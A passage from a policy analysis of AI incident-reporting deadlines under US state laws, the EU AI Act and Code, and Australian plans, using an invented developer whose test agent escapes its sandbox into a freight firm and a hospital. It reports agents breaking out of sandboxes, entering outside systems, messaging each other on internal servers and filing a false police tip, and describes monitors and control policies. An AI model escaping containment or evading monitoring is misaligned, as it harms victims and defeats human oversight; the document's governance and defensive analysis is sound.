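The freight company might notice the login and email Arden's customer support address, with a log showing that the connection came from Arden's network. Under the data-protection guidelines, a company that receives clear evidence of a breach from a third party counts as aware of it. If the email contained only a suspicion, Arden could briefly investigate before it counted as aware.

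The state laws are less clear, because the person who opens the email may know nothing about agents. If handling complaints is part of that person's job, the developer will probably be treated as knowing what the email says, and time spent forwarding it internally will count toward the deadline. When OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the cybersecurity agency received the email four days after someone first read it. A developer that took four days to forward a victim's message to its security team could miss a 72-hour deadline before the team saw the message.

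An unopened email is closer to the unread alert, but the argument against the developer is stronger. Illinois, for example, requires frontier developers to publish a way to contact them. A developer that publishes an address and doesn't read the messages has little excuse, although under California's wording it may still not have discovered the incident.

#### An event whose seriousness emerges later

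In the earlier example, Arden understands the break-in on Thursday. Three weeks later, it learns that the agent had also changed a booking, which sent a lorry to the wrong loading bay, where it injured a worker. The loss-of-control category requires an injury, so Arden couldn't have discovered a critical safety incident on that Thursday. The deadline runs from when Arden learns of the injury and has reason to connect it with the agent.

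Data-protection law is stricter. Wyrick Robbins' *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Final Guidelines* quotes the regulators' position that notification need not wait for a full assessment of risk and impact. This position is workable because a company must report a data breach unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk, so uncertainty about the harm is a reason to report. The state AI laws usually make harm part of the definition of an incident, which gives a developer who is unsure about the harm a reason not to report.

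A developer may also have all the facts and only later understand what they mean. If Anthropic's September finding about its models' behaviour had made the break-ins reportable, California's deadline would plausibly have run from that finding. In New York and Illinois, a regulator could ask whether the transcripts staff had already read in July were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

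### What the developer ought to have known

*Constructive knowledge* is what the law treats a company as knowing because it would have found out by taking reasonable care. Under the US rule on breaches of health records, for example, an organisation "discovers" a breach on the first day it knows about it or would have known with reasonable diligence. None of the AI laws contains such a clause. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature declared that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but this general statement about developing and deploying models would be a weak basis for starting a deadline before the developer actually knew of an incident.

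There is a good argument for adding a constructive-knowledge clause like the one for health records. If the deadline runs from actual knowledge, a developer that looks less carefully for incidents gets more time to report them, and Anthropic would have had at least six extra months after the January break-in. The clause would also prevent staff from delaying the deadline by keeping bad news from their managers.

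The main objection to backdating the deadline is that it is unfair. The alert that mattered looks obvious after an incident, but it may have been one of a thousand that day. Developers have no agreed standard for how quickly to read alerts or search old transcripts, and the federal guidance on monitoring is voluntary. A backdated deadline may also have expired before the developer could meet it, as Arden's would have.

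The arguments about proof are more evenly balanced. A regulator can use a timestamp to establish when a monitor raised an alert, which is much easier than establishing what an engineer believed at a given time. But to prove constructive knowledge, the regulator must also show when a reasonably careful developer would have understood the alert, and experts might put that anywhere from a day to three weeks later. The evidence is on the developer's own machines, and a developer with poor monitoring will have less of it, so a constructive knowledge rule could be easiest to enforce against the companies that monitor best.

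It would be better to keep the New York and Illinois rule, which starts the reporting period when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and add a separate duty to review alerts. If the law required developers to review every high-severity alert within 24 hours, and Monday's alert was in that class, Arden would have broken the rule at 14:20 on Tuesday, and a regulator could prove it from two timestamps. Arden's report on Friday would still have been on time, so it would have had a reason to send it. European data-protection law similarly treats failing to report a breach and failing to have adequate security as separate infringements.

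A review duty also has weaknesses. Legislators would have to choose the time limit, and a developer could reduce its workload by rating more alerts as low, unless a regulator sampled those too. The duty also would not help where the monitor raised no alert, as may have happened with the false police tip.

Constructive knowledge should remain only for cases where a developer deliberately avoids learning of an incident. If a manager suspects an incident and tells staff not to open the logs, the usual fairness objection does not apply, because the company chose not to know. Courts in other fields often treat this *wilful blindness* as equivalent to knowledge, and legislators could write the same rule into the AI laws without making developers responsible for every alert they honestly missed.

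## Deadlines, recipients and contents of a report

Suppose Arden's break-in was reportable everywhere and Arden learned of it on Thursday at 15:00. New York's law would require a report by Sunday at 15:00, the EU Code by Tuesday, and California's law by the Friday 15 days after the discovery. A developer subject to all three will in practice treat Sunday as the deadline for all of them, because it can't easily tell one government about an incident and keep it from another for 12 more days.

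California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). New York's go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. In the EU, developers of the most capable models report to the AI Office.

| Regime | Legal force | Time limit | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | State law, in force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Cal OES; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |
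| New York, RAISE Act | State law from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | DIGIT; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large frontier developers only |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU law, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
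| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | None of its own |
| White House task force's demand | Statement by advisers, not law | "Immediately" | No office named | None specified |
| Australia's planned rules | Accepted by the government, not yet law | Not yet set | Not yet set | Not yet set |

Illinois's SB 315 likewise has an ordinary deadline and a shorter one for urgent cases.

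SB 53 does not make clear whether an urgent notice to the police also satisfies the duty to tell Cal OES. The 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could mean that the urgent notice replaces the ordinary report. Sending both is safer, since the law does not require the police to pass the notice on to Cal OES. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES, which must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review those from the public.

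### Penalties and enforcement

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report but sets a penalty only for large ones. A company with annual revenue of $400 million therefore has the same duty to report as its larger competitors but faces no fine under this law if it fails to. New York's main penalties also apply only to large developers.

The state penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million about every 26 minutes. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the same company could face a fine of up to $600 million. State penalties apply to each violation, so a developer that hid ten incidents would risk more, but still far less than in the EU. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and National Law Review notes that New York's law gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

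By December 2026, none of these authorities appears to have penalised a developer for a late or missing incident report. New York's law is not yet in force, though the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. California's law has been in force for almost a year, but it probably didn't cover the incidents that made the news. The EU's general-purpose model rules have applied since August 2025, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. That was 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The closest step to enforcement so far is the AI Office's contact with OpenAI over the RubyGems incident, which has not publicly led to a penalty.

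Cal OES's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of agency reports. It may provide the first official figures on reporting. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that few incidents met the definition, that developers missed them, or that developers found them and did not report them.

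### The EU's limits by type of harm

Article 55 does not fix a number of days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI is general-purpose AI) does so for companies that sign it. They must send a first report within:

- two days of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
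- ten days of a death
- 15 days of serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

Each limit runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the Code allows more time only in exceptional circumstances.

The Code gives companies ten days to report a death but only five to report a cyberattack, even though a death is worse. The deadlines probably reflect how much an authority can still do. An intruder may still be inside a network on the fifth day, whereas the investigation of a death can wait until the tenth. But a model that has caused one death may cause another the next day, and the Code's timetable has no equivalent of the 24-hour rule in California and New York.

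After its first report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days of resolution. If OpenAI became aware of its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July. If it reported on 25 July and the incident was still unresolved, its first update was due by 22 August.

An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company therefore has considerable influence over when the 60 days begin. It has to keep sending updates until then, which makes this less of a loophole.

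A company can cover several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. Anthropic could have used this rule for its first three break-ins, which it found in a single search.

These limits are easy to confuse with those in Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers *high-risk systems*, such as AI used in hiring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the Article 73 limits as two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The Article 73 limits are set in the law itself and include no five-day limit for cybersecurity incidents.

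A frontier developer may still need to know both sets of rules. If it sells a hiring system built on its own model, one event could require a report about the model and another about the system. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 EU amending law, simplifies this for some providers by having them send Article 73 reports directly to the AI Office within the same time limits.

### What a first report contains

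California requires a report to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Arden could write three of these in a few minutes, but the reasons would take longer because a lawyer would have to decide which legal category fits.

The EU Code lists nine items to report, and act legal describes a Commission template for them. The first seven belong in the initial report. The table assumes that Arden stopped the test on Thursday afternoon and phoned the freight company on Friday morning.

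| Item | What Arden could write on Friday |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Monday 14:00 to Thursday afternoon, end time approximate |
| Harm and victims | Agent read customer records at one freight company; number unknown |
| Chain of events | Open connection through the download server, working password, login |
| Model | The unreleased agent and its version |
| Evidence of the model's involvement | Logs from the sandbox and the network |
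| The company's response | Test stopped, freight company told |
| What authorities should do | Warn other developers who use the same server software |
| Root cause | Not needed yet |
| Related patterns, including near misses | Not needed yet |

Arden doesn't have to wait to report until it can count the records. Under the Code, companies report to the best of their knowledge and record which information they don't yet have. The level of detail also depends on how severe the incident is.

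This works because the facts an authority needs first are usually not the ones that take longest to find. An official deciding on Friday whether to warn other companies needs to know that the download server passes traffic to the internet, but can learn later why the agent chose to use the password. OpenAI's later review found that an agent had first written to the internal server on 20 April, which a first report in July could not reasonably have included.

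A first notice with few details is useful only if a fuller one follows. The EU Code requires updates. The California Legislature only permits them, providing that a developer that learns more "may file an amended report", and National Law Review reports that New York also permits amendments. A developer could therefore tell either state that the cause of an incident is unknown, find it a week later and never update the report.

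The template also lacks a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which act legal would have expected. An official could mistake the guesses in Friday's report for Arden's final account, so Arden should label each version itself.

The Code also asks companies to keep their documentation for at least five years. An investigator could then compare Arden's first report with what its staff knew at the time, long after the freight company had deleted its own logs.

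### Summaries of risk from internal use

A developer can report an incident only after someone has noticed it. Large frontier developers must also send the states regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

In California, developers send these summaries to Cal OES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify in writing. New York's current guidance gives developers 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so a summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the New York office's agreement, but in California it only has to tell Cal OES.

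The summaries could give officials their only regular information about unreleased models, but they have two limitations. California requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that made no assessment in a quarter could have nothing to send. Repeated empty quarters would raise the question of whether the company was following its published plan, which must explain how it assesses and manages these risks. SB 53 also doesn't require the summaries to list near misses, so a developer could describe the risk of escape in general terms without mentioning that an agent had escaped in May.

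The quarterly summaries also come too late to serve as warnings. OpenAI's staff saw agents using the internet without permission around 26 May. If New York's timetable had applied in 2026, the summary for that quarter would have been due on 30 July, 19 days after the agents entered Hugging Face.

### Federal reports in place of California's

Under SB 53, a developer can comply with California's reporting rules by declaring that it will follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document designated by Cal OES, and then following it. Cal OES may designate a document if it aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If the document later stops meeting that standard for reporting, Cal OES must withdraw the designation.

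A developer that declares it will follow a designated document and then fails to do so breaks California law, even if the document is federal guidance that is voluntary for everyone else. This lets the state make a federal standard binding without writing its own.

However, the federal text doesn't have to require a report to California. If Arden reported only to a federal office, Cal OES might never learn of the incident or include it in its annual report. The state would have to rely on the federal government to share the report, and SB 53 can't require it to do so.

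The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA might qualify under SB 53, which accepts guidance documents. Cal OES would have to decide whether the guidance's advice on notifying government is as strict as a 15-day limit.

SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract forbade Arden to disclose an incident to anyone outside the department, Arden could argue that the contract prevailed.

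### Demands that are not yet law

#### The White House task force

On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force demanded that AI companies report security incidents immediately and repair the damage. According to RMF24's Polish report, *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the task force said it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs and expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement.

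CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes the task force as a group of advisers, and advisers can't create a legal duty, although the statement sounds like one. Companies with government contracts may well comply anyway. But "immediately" has no agreed meaning, and a company that wants to comply has to guess how many hours it has and which office to call.

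The task force's original instructions were milder. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the task force would review how companies tell federal authorities about breaches, hacks and *jailbreaks* (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), and recommend improvements within existing law. The office of its head, Jay Clayton, spoke of voluntary standards rather than mandatory restrictions.

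The plan was still unfinished when the task force met on 12 November. The vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December, so some existing legal protection could lapse before the new standards are in place.

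#### Australia

Australia has gone further towards a compulsory rule. On 10 November, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach. Reports differ on how firm the commitment is. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says the government will require companies to report immediately when their models "go rogue". UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, says the review asked the government to *consider* compulsory reporting with set deadlines.

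Both can be true, since a government may accept a recommendation to consider something and also intend to do it. Prime Minister Albanese listed mandatory reporting among the recommendations he had accepted. But 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, an Albanian report citing Reuters, notes that turning the recommendations into legal duties is a later step. The announcement has not yet given any developer a new duty.

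HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that national standards due by the end of 2026 would set out a proper way to notify the government. This should prevent another report from being sent as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. The reporting deadline is still unclear. A new regulator could impose significant penalties, with some protection for companies that report on time.

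The rule would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, according to Albanese. It could therefore cover much of what US state laws leave out, such as cases where an agent exceeds its limits without injuring anyone.

OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the Medicare breach. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

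### Cybersecurity and privacy deadlines for the same event

The freight company may have tighter deadlines than Arden, even though it did nothing wrong. Cybersecurity and privacy laws usually place the reporting duty on the organisation that the agent entered.

Suppose the freight company first heard of the login when Arden called on Friday at 09:00. Its own deadlines would depend on where it operates and what the agent read.

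| Rule | When it would apply | Due |
|---|---|---|
| India's cyber-incident rules, six hours | The company's Indian operations are affected | Friday 15:00 |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2), early warning in 24 hours and fuller notice in 72 | The company is in a sector the directive covers and the incident is significant | Saturday 09:00 and Monday 09:00 |
| EU data protection (GDPR), 72 hours | The records contain personal data under EU law and the breach may put people at risk | Monday 09:00 |
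| US securities rule, four business days | The company is publicly traded and decides that the incident is material | Four business days after that decision |
| US state breach laws | The records include protected types of personal information | Varies by state |

The Indian deadline would expire on Sunday at 15:00, exactly two days before Arden's earliest one. It is also the deadline most clearly written with AI in mind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that India lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events that trigger its existing six-hour reporting duty.

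The freight company depends on Arden for much of what it has to report. It can see that someone logged in, but Arden's logs may be the only quick way to learn which records the agent read and whether it copied them. If Arden waited to share this information until it had finished its own investigation, the freight company would have to tell several regulators that it didn't know what the agent had read or copied.

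Arden may have parallel duties. When agents took over one of OpenAI's internal servers, OpenAI was both the developer and a victim. A publicly traded developer would also have to consider whether the incident was material to its own investors.

Each regulator wants different information about the events of Monday afternoon. A data-protection authority wants to know whose records the agent read, and Cal OES wants to know why the event is a critical safety incident. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) warns that one AI decision can break several laws at once and that the penalties can add up. If Arden and the freight company agreed on one set of facts, they would at least avoid contradicting each other by accident.

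### Countries without a reporting duty

Most governments have no comparable AI rule. Schwab and colleagues looked for duties to report serious AI incidents in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. They left out the United States and China, so their figures don't include US state laws. By the end of July 2026 they had 105 records on the subject. Of these, 27 describe a provision that requires or recommends some form of reporting, and the other 78 are confirmed absences, where they looked for a duty and found none.

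The figure of 78 is the number of records, not countries. Eight of the 20 jurisdictions had no reporting duty at all: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had none of their own but are subject to EU law.

Many of the 27 provisions are weak. Schwab and colleagues think an enforceable duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence for failing to report, but only six provisions stated a definite time limit and 19 stated no consequence. Three had both a limit and a consequence: two EU provisions on high-risk systems and a Brazilian rule requiring courts to report incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours.

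Outside the EU, they found no binding duty in force that required AI providers to report serious incidents. If Arden's agent broke into a company in Toronto, Arden might therefore have no AI-specific duty to tell a Canadian authority, even if the same break-in in Paris would create one. Canada's privacy law might still apply to the company that was broken into.

Some unusual provisions are worth copying. South Korea's voluntary guidance for the financial sector asks companies to report an AI incident that may happen, before any harm occurs, if it could threaten the financial system. India's AI guidelines attach no penalty to reports to a proposed national database, to encourage more reporting.

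No provision in the sample created a body to combine reports from different developers. If agents from four companies escaped through the same flaw, four offices could each receive one report, and none would know that the incidents were related.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. It assessed 24 countries on publicly available information and found that fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It used a broader test of readiness than Schwab and colleagues did, so the two results are not directly comparable.

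### Three days or fifteen

New York gives developers 72 hours to report the kind of incident for which California allows 15 days. The main argument for the shorter limit is that other organisations may be in danger while the developer investigates. According to HeadTopics, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is right, a report filed at 72 hours would come too late to warn everyone before the first attack, but it would still help organisations that attackers had not yet reached.

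A deadline also stops an investigation from dragging on. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but didn't write to Services Australia until 10 September. If a law had required it to notify the agency within 15 days, counting from 12 August, the notice would have been due by 27 August, 14 days before the actual one. A 72-hour limit would have made it due 12 days earlier still.

Schwab and colleagues argue that the existence of a time limit matters more than its length, because a duty without one "has no point at which it can be breached". This is slightly overstated, since a regulator could reasonably call four weeks of silence an undue delay, though it would have to argue the point in every case. In the Medicare example, introducing a 15-day limit and then shortening it to three days would each have made almost the same difference.

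Early facts are often unreliable, which is the usual objection to short deadlines, but 12 extra days may not help much. Anthropic published its first account on 30 July, found a fourth break-in in August and revised its explanation of the models' behaviour in September. A report sent 15 days after the July post would still have contained the old explanation. By contrast, OpenAI took only a day to connect the alert of 19 July to Hugging Face. A 15-day limit is too late for important facts that emerge within hours and too early for those that take months.

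A stronger objection is that reporting distracts from containment. The engineer who understands the incident may be the only person who can both write up the chain of events and shut the agent out. A large developer can give the writing to someone else, but a smaller one may have no one to spare on a weekend. Requiring less information in the report solves most of this problem. California's form needs a few sentences, whereas the EU Code's seven items could take a team most of a day.

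Short deadlines may also lead to more mistaken reports. An authority that acts on one could warn the wrong companies or have them shut down a system that was never at risk. Officials can reduce that danger by treating a first notice as provisional, but only if they can count on a correction.

The best arrangement is a very brief first notice with a short deadline, followed by compulsory updates. The EU's NIS2 directive does this for cybersecurity, requiring a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. New York also sets a short deadline but lets developers decide whether to amend their reports, so it could receive only the first, least reliable account of an incident. DIGIT may be able to require updates through its own rules, without new legislation.

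## Turning an alert into a timely report

Before an incident, a developer can decide who may call a regulator, which events count as serious, when to involve a lawyer and what has to happen before agents run again. If it waits until an incident to decide who may call a regulator, it will use up part of its 72 hours doing so. NIST, NSA and CISA group their ten voluntary practices of October 2026 into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Practices 3 and 4 concern the monitors, and the other eight cover most of what a developer needs between an alert and a report.

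### An invented hospital case

Suppose Arden is testing an unreleased agent on a copy of a hospital's software. The agent escapes its sandbox and locks staff at the real hospital out of the system that records which drugs each patient has had. Arden's monitor raises an alert on Tuesday 2 March 2027 at 02:00. A reviewer first reads it on Thursday at 10:00. On Friday at 16:00, the hospital confirms that a patient received a drug twice and was injured.

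The table shows when each time limit would expire if counted from each of the three moments. Limits set in days appear as dates, and the EU rows apply only if the hospital is in the EU.

| Limit | From the alert (Tuesday 02:00) | From the first reading (Thursday 10:00) | From the confirmed injury (Friday 16:00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and California, 24 hours, if danger continues | Wed 3 March, 02:00 | Fri 5 March, 10:00 | Sat 6 March, 16:00 |
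| New York, 72 hours | Fri 5 March, 02:00 | Sun 7 March, 10:00 | Mon 8 March, 16:00 |
| California, 15 days | Wed 17 March | Fri 19 March | Sat 20 March |
| EU Code, two days (critical infrastructure) | Thu 4 March | Sat 6 March | Sun 7 March |
| EU Code, five days (cybersecurity breach) | Sun 7 March | Tue 9 March | Wed 10 March |
| EU Code, 15 days (serious harm to health) | Wed 17 March | Fri 19 March | Sat 20 March |

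The unread alert probably doesn't start any of these periods. The states' loss-of-control category requires an injury, so New York's 72 hours most likely run from Friday at 16:00. But on Thursday morning the reviewer could already see that a hospital had been without its drug records for two days. A regulator might argue that this supported a reasonable belief that someone had been harmed. If a court agreed, a report sent just before the Monday deadline would be about 30 hours late.

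Arden can avoid the argument over the start time by sending a short first report on Thursday evening. At 10:00 that day, it still has 16 hours before the earliest possible end of New York's 72 hours. Whichever start a court later chooses, a report that evening meets every limit in the table except the 24 hours counted from the alert. That limit expired 32 hours before anyone opened the alert, so only faster triage could have met it.

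If it turns out that nobody was hurt, Arden has spent only a few hours on a confidential report that it can amend, whereas a late report could bring a penalty.

The 24-hour rule matters if the drug records are still unavailable on Thursday and patients remain in danger. If the 24 hours run from the first reading, Arden has until Friday at 10:00 to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Taken literally, however, the rule covers a *critical safety incident* that poses an imminent risk, and a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only once it injures somebody. Arden's duty to warn about the danger would then begin only after the first patient was harmed. A sensible developer would not rely on this interpretation, and the hospital needs a telephone call within minutes anyway.

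For an EU hospital, the two-day limit depends on whether the disruption is irreversible. If the hospital restores its records from a backup on Friday, the limit may never have applied, but Arden can't know on Thursday whether the backup will work. Arden should therefore plan for two days and correct the classification later if needed.

### Severity levels that match the law

Under Practice 2, developers should set severity scores before an incident occurs, but the practice doesn't include a scale. Arden's scale might have four levels, each linked to the legal categories that an incident at that level could fall under.

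| Level | Example | Category it may meet | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A filter blocks an agent's attempt to reach a forbidden address | Federal near miss | Count it and review weekly |
| 2 | An agent bypasses a limit inside Arden's own systems | Federal control incident; state deception category if it misled Arden | Stop the agent; call a lawyer the same day |
| 3 | An agent enters or alters an outsider's system, or copies its own weights to one | As level 2, plus the EU Code's serious cybersecurity breach | Stop similar agents too; call a lawyer within an hour |
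| 4 | Someone may be hurt, or an essential service has stopped | State loss-of-control or catastrophe category; the EU limits for infrastructure, health or death | Page everyone at once; telephone the victim |

The levels help keep responders from treating an escape as a technical fault. OpenAI's responders let the evaluation that triggered the 27 June alert continue once they had an explanation for the activity. A scale like Arden's would also have required them to decide whether an agent had crossed a limit.

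The scale must also cover more than security incidents. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials had known. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the event doesn't fit neatly into the EU Code's categories either. On Arden's scale it would be level 3, because the agents altered somebody else's website.

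*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a more systematic way to decide what counts as an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model is safe enough. Any event that weakened one of the claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

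The method would catch escapes early if it were applied to testing. If Arden had claimed in writing that agents in its sandbox can't reach the internet, a single connection would disprove the claim, without anyone having to estimate the effect on catastrophic risk. By that standard, OpenAI would have had an incident on about 26 May, when staff saw agents using the internet without permission. The weakness is that the developer writes the claims, so a company that promised less would have fewer incidents to report.

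### Controls and approval before a test starts

Practice 1 is to limit what an agent can do. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to give agents only the access their tasks need, restrict them to a list of approved network addresses and route any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. Developers should discard test machines after one use where possible and let agents communicate only through intended channels. For weeks, OpenAI's agents left one another messages on an internal server, which single-use machines would have made harder.

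The agencies also want instructions that state the task's scope and restrictions. A clearer instruction about sending forms might have prevented the false police tip, but an agent can ignore instructions, so the agencies list them alongside technical limits.

A control policy is the part of practice 1 most directly relevant to deadlines. It sets out the intended response to defined scenarios, and software carries out that response automatically. Arden could have a rule that any connection from a sandbox to a medical network stops the agent at once. With that rule, the hospital would still have had an incident at 02:00 on Tuesday, but the agent would not have stayed in its systems until Thursday.

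Practice 2 adds approval by senior leaders. National Law Review explains that developers should make a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and start only when leadership is satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs, which makes the practice workable for a company that starts thousands of them, but a mistaken assumption in the assessment can affect every run it covers.

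Anthropic's earlier break-ins show how such an assumption arises. According to Parnes, the test machines were on the live internet because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic's evaluation partner. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities. Arden's contract with an outside evaluator could require the evaluator to call within an hour whenever an agent reaches a real system, and could state which of them checks the network settings. Without the one-hour requirement, the evaluator might know about an incident for days before Arden does.

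Drills are the easiest way to find the remaining gaps. If Arden had staged a false hospital alert at 02:00 one Tuesday in February, it would have learned that nobody reads the overnight queue until Thursday.

### When triage must call a lawyer

A reviewer who has 15 minutes for each alert can't decide whether an event demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The rule for calling a lawyer should therefore depend on facts that a reviewer can see. Arden's reviewers might ask four questions:

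- Has the agent reached an outside system that its task did not allow?
- Could anyone be hurt?
- Did the agent hide something from staff or from a monitor?
- Has anyone, or any agent, copied the model's weights without permission?

A reviewer who answers "yes" or "I can't tell" to any of these questions calls the lawyer on duty. "I can't tell" is included because the facts may already support a reasonable belief while the reviewer is still unsure. Without this rule, an engineer could have facts that started a deadline and not know it.

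American companies are preparing for a similar problem under CIRCIA, a pending federal rule on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* advises them to involve lawyers in assessing an event, so that lawyers and security staff work from the same facts. Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* explains that the rule's 72-hour period would start once the company had a reasonable belief, based on facts, that an incident had occurred, even if the forensic investigation was unfinished.

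The drawback is frequent interruptions. If 2 per cent of 1,000 daily alerts met Arden's test, a lawyer would receive 20 calls a day, most of them false alarms. Arden could make its questions more precise, but it would be risky to let reviewers screen out calls by guessing what the lawyer would say.

### One person with authority to notify

Arden should name one person to send reports and a deputy for nights and holidays, both with the power to notify an authority or a victim without waiting for a meeting or the chief executive's approval. The person leading the technical response should not also have this job, because stopping the agent will take their full attention.

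This rule keeps a company from leaving a known incident unreported, as OpenAI did for weeks after it found the Medicare breach. Someone deciding only whether Services Australia needed a warning would probably have sent one in August. Arden could strengthen the rule by requiring a notice after 12 hours unless the responsible person records a reason to wait.

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must assign clear responsibility at every level for the oversight of systemic risk, its day-to-day management, support and monitoring, and independent checks that the arrangements work. Day-to-day management includes managing the response to serious incidents. Signatories also agree to give the responsible people enough staff, money and information, but they can choose who those people are.

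Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the plan it uses to comply with California's law and the Code, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU, where the Irish company's board oversees systemic risk. A regulator can see from this which company to hold responsible, but not who at the company would decide whether to report an incident.

### A dated record of each decision

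Arden should write down what its staff know, what they decide and why, starting when they first read the alert. The record for the hospital case might look like this.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| Thursday 10:00 | Reviewer opens Tuesday's alert and sees a real hospital's address |
| 10:10 | Reviewer rates it level 4; on-call engineer stops the agent and every similar one |
| 10:20 | Engineer telephones the hospital's security desk and notes who answered |
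| 10:40 | Duty lawyer joins; hospital says its drug records are still unavailable |
| 11:15 | Notifying officer decides to count from Tuesday 02:00, since the legal start is uncertain |
| 11:30 | Notifying officer warns the police by telephone under the 24-hour rule |
| 18:00 | Arden sends first reports to DIGIT and Cal OES, marked "initial" |
| Friday 16:00 | Hospital confirms an injury |
| Friday 17:00 | Arden amends both reports |

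The record lets Arden prove when it learned each fact, which would decide a dispute about a late report. It also prevents people on a later shift from dismissing a pattern somebody has already noticed. A shared record of OpenAI's early alerts and what its staff had seen in May might have made the connection clearer.

Decisions not to report need entries too. Suppose Arden's lawyer concludes on Thursday that no law applies because nobody is hurt. If news arrives on Friday that someone was hurt, the answer changes, and staff can see from the written reason which assumption failed. Such a record can embarrass the company later, so staff may be tempted to keep it vague.

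Besides incident records, signatories of the EU Code keep documentation about the model, including its evaluations and safety measures, for at least ten years after its release. This helps investigators find out whether the developer had seen similar behaviour before the incident.

### Stopping the agent

Practice 6 calls for software that automatically shuts down the affected run and pauses similar agents. The Vanguard USA reports that developers should have shutdown policies for failures of their controls as well as for an agent's misbehaviour.

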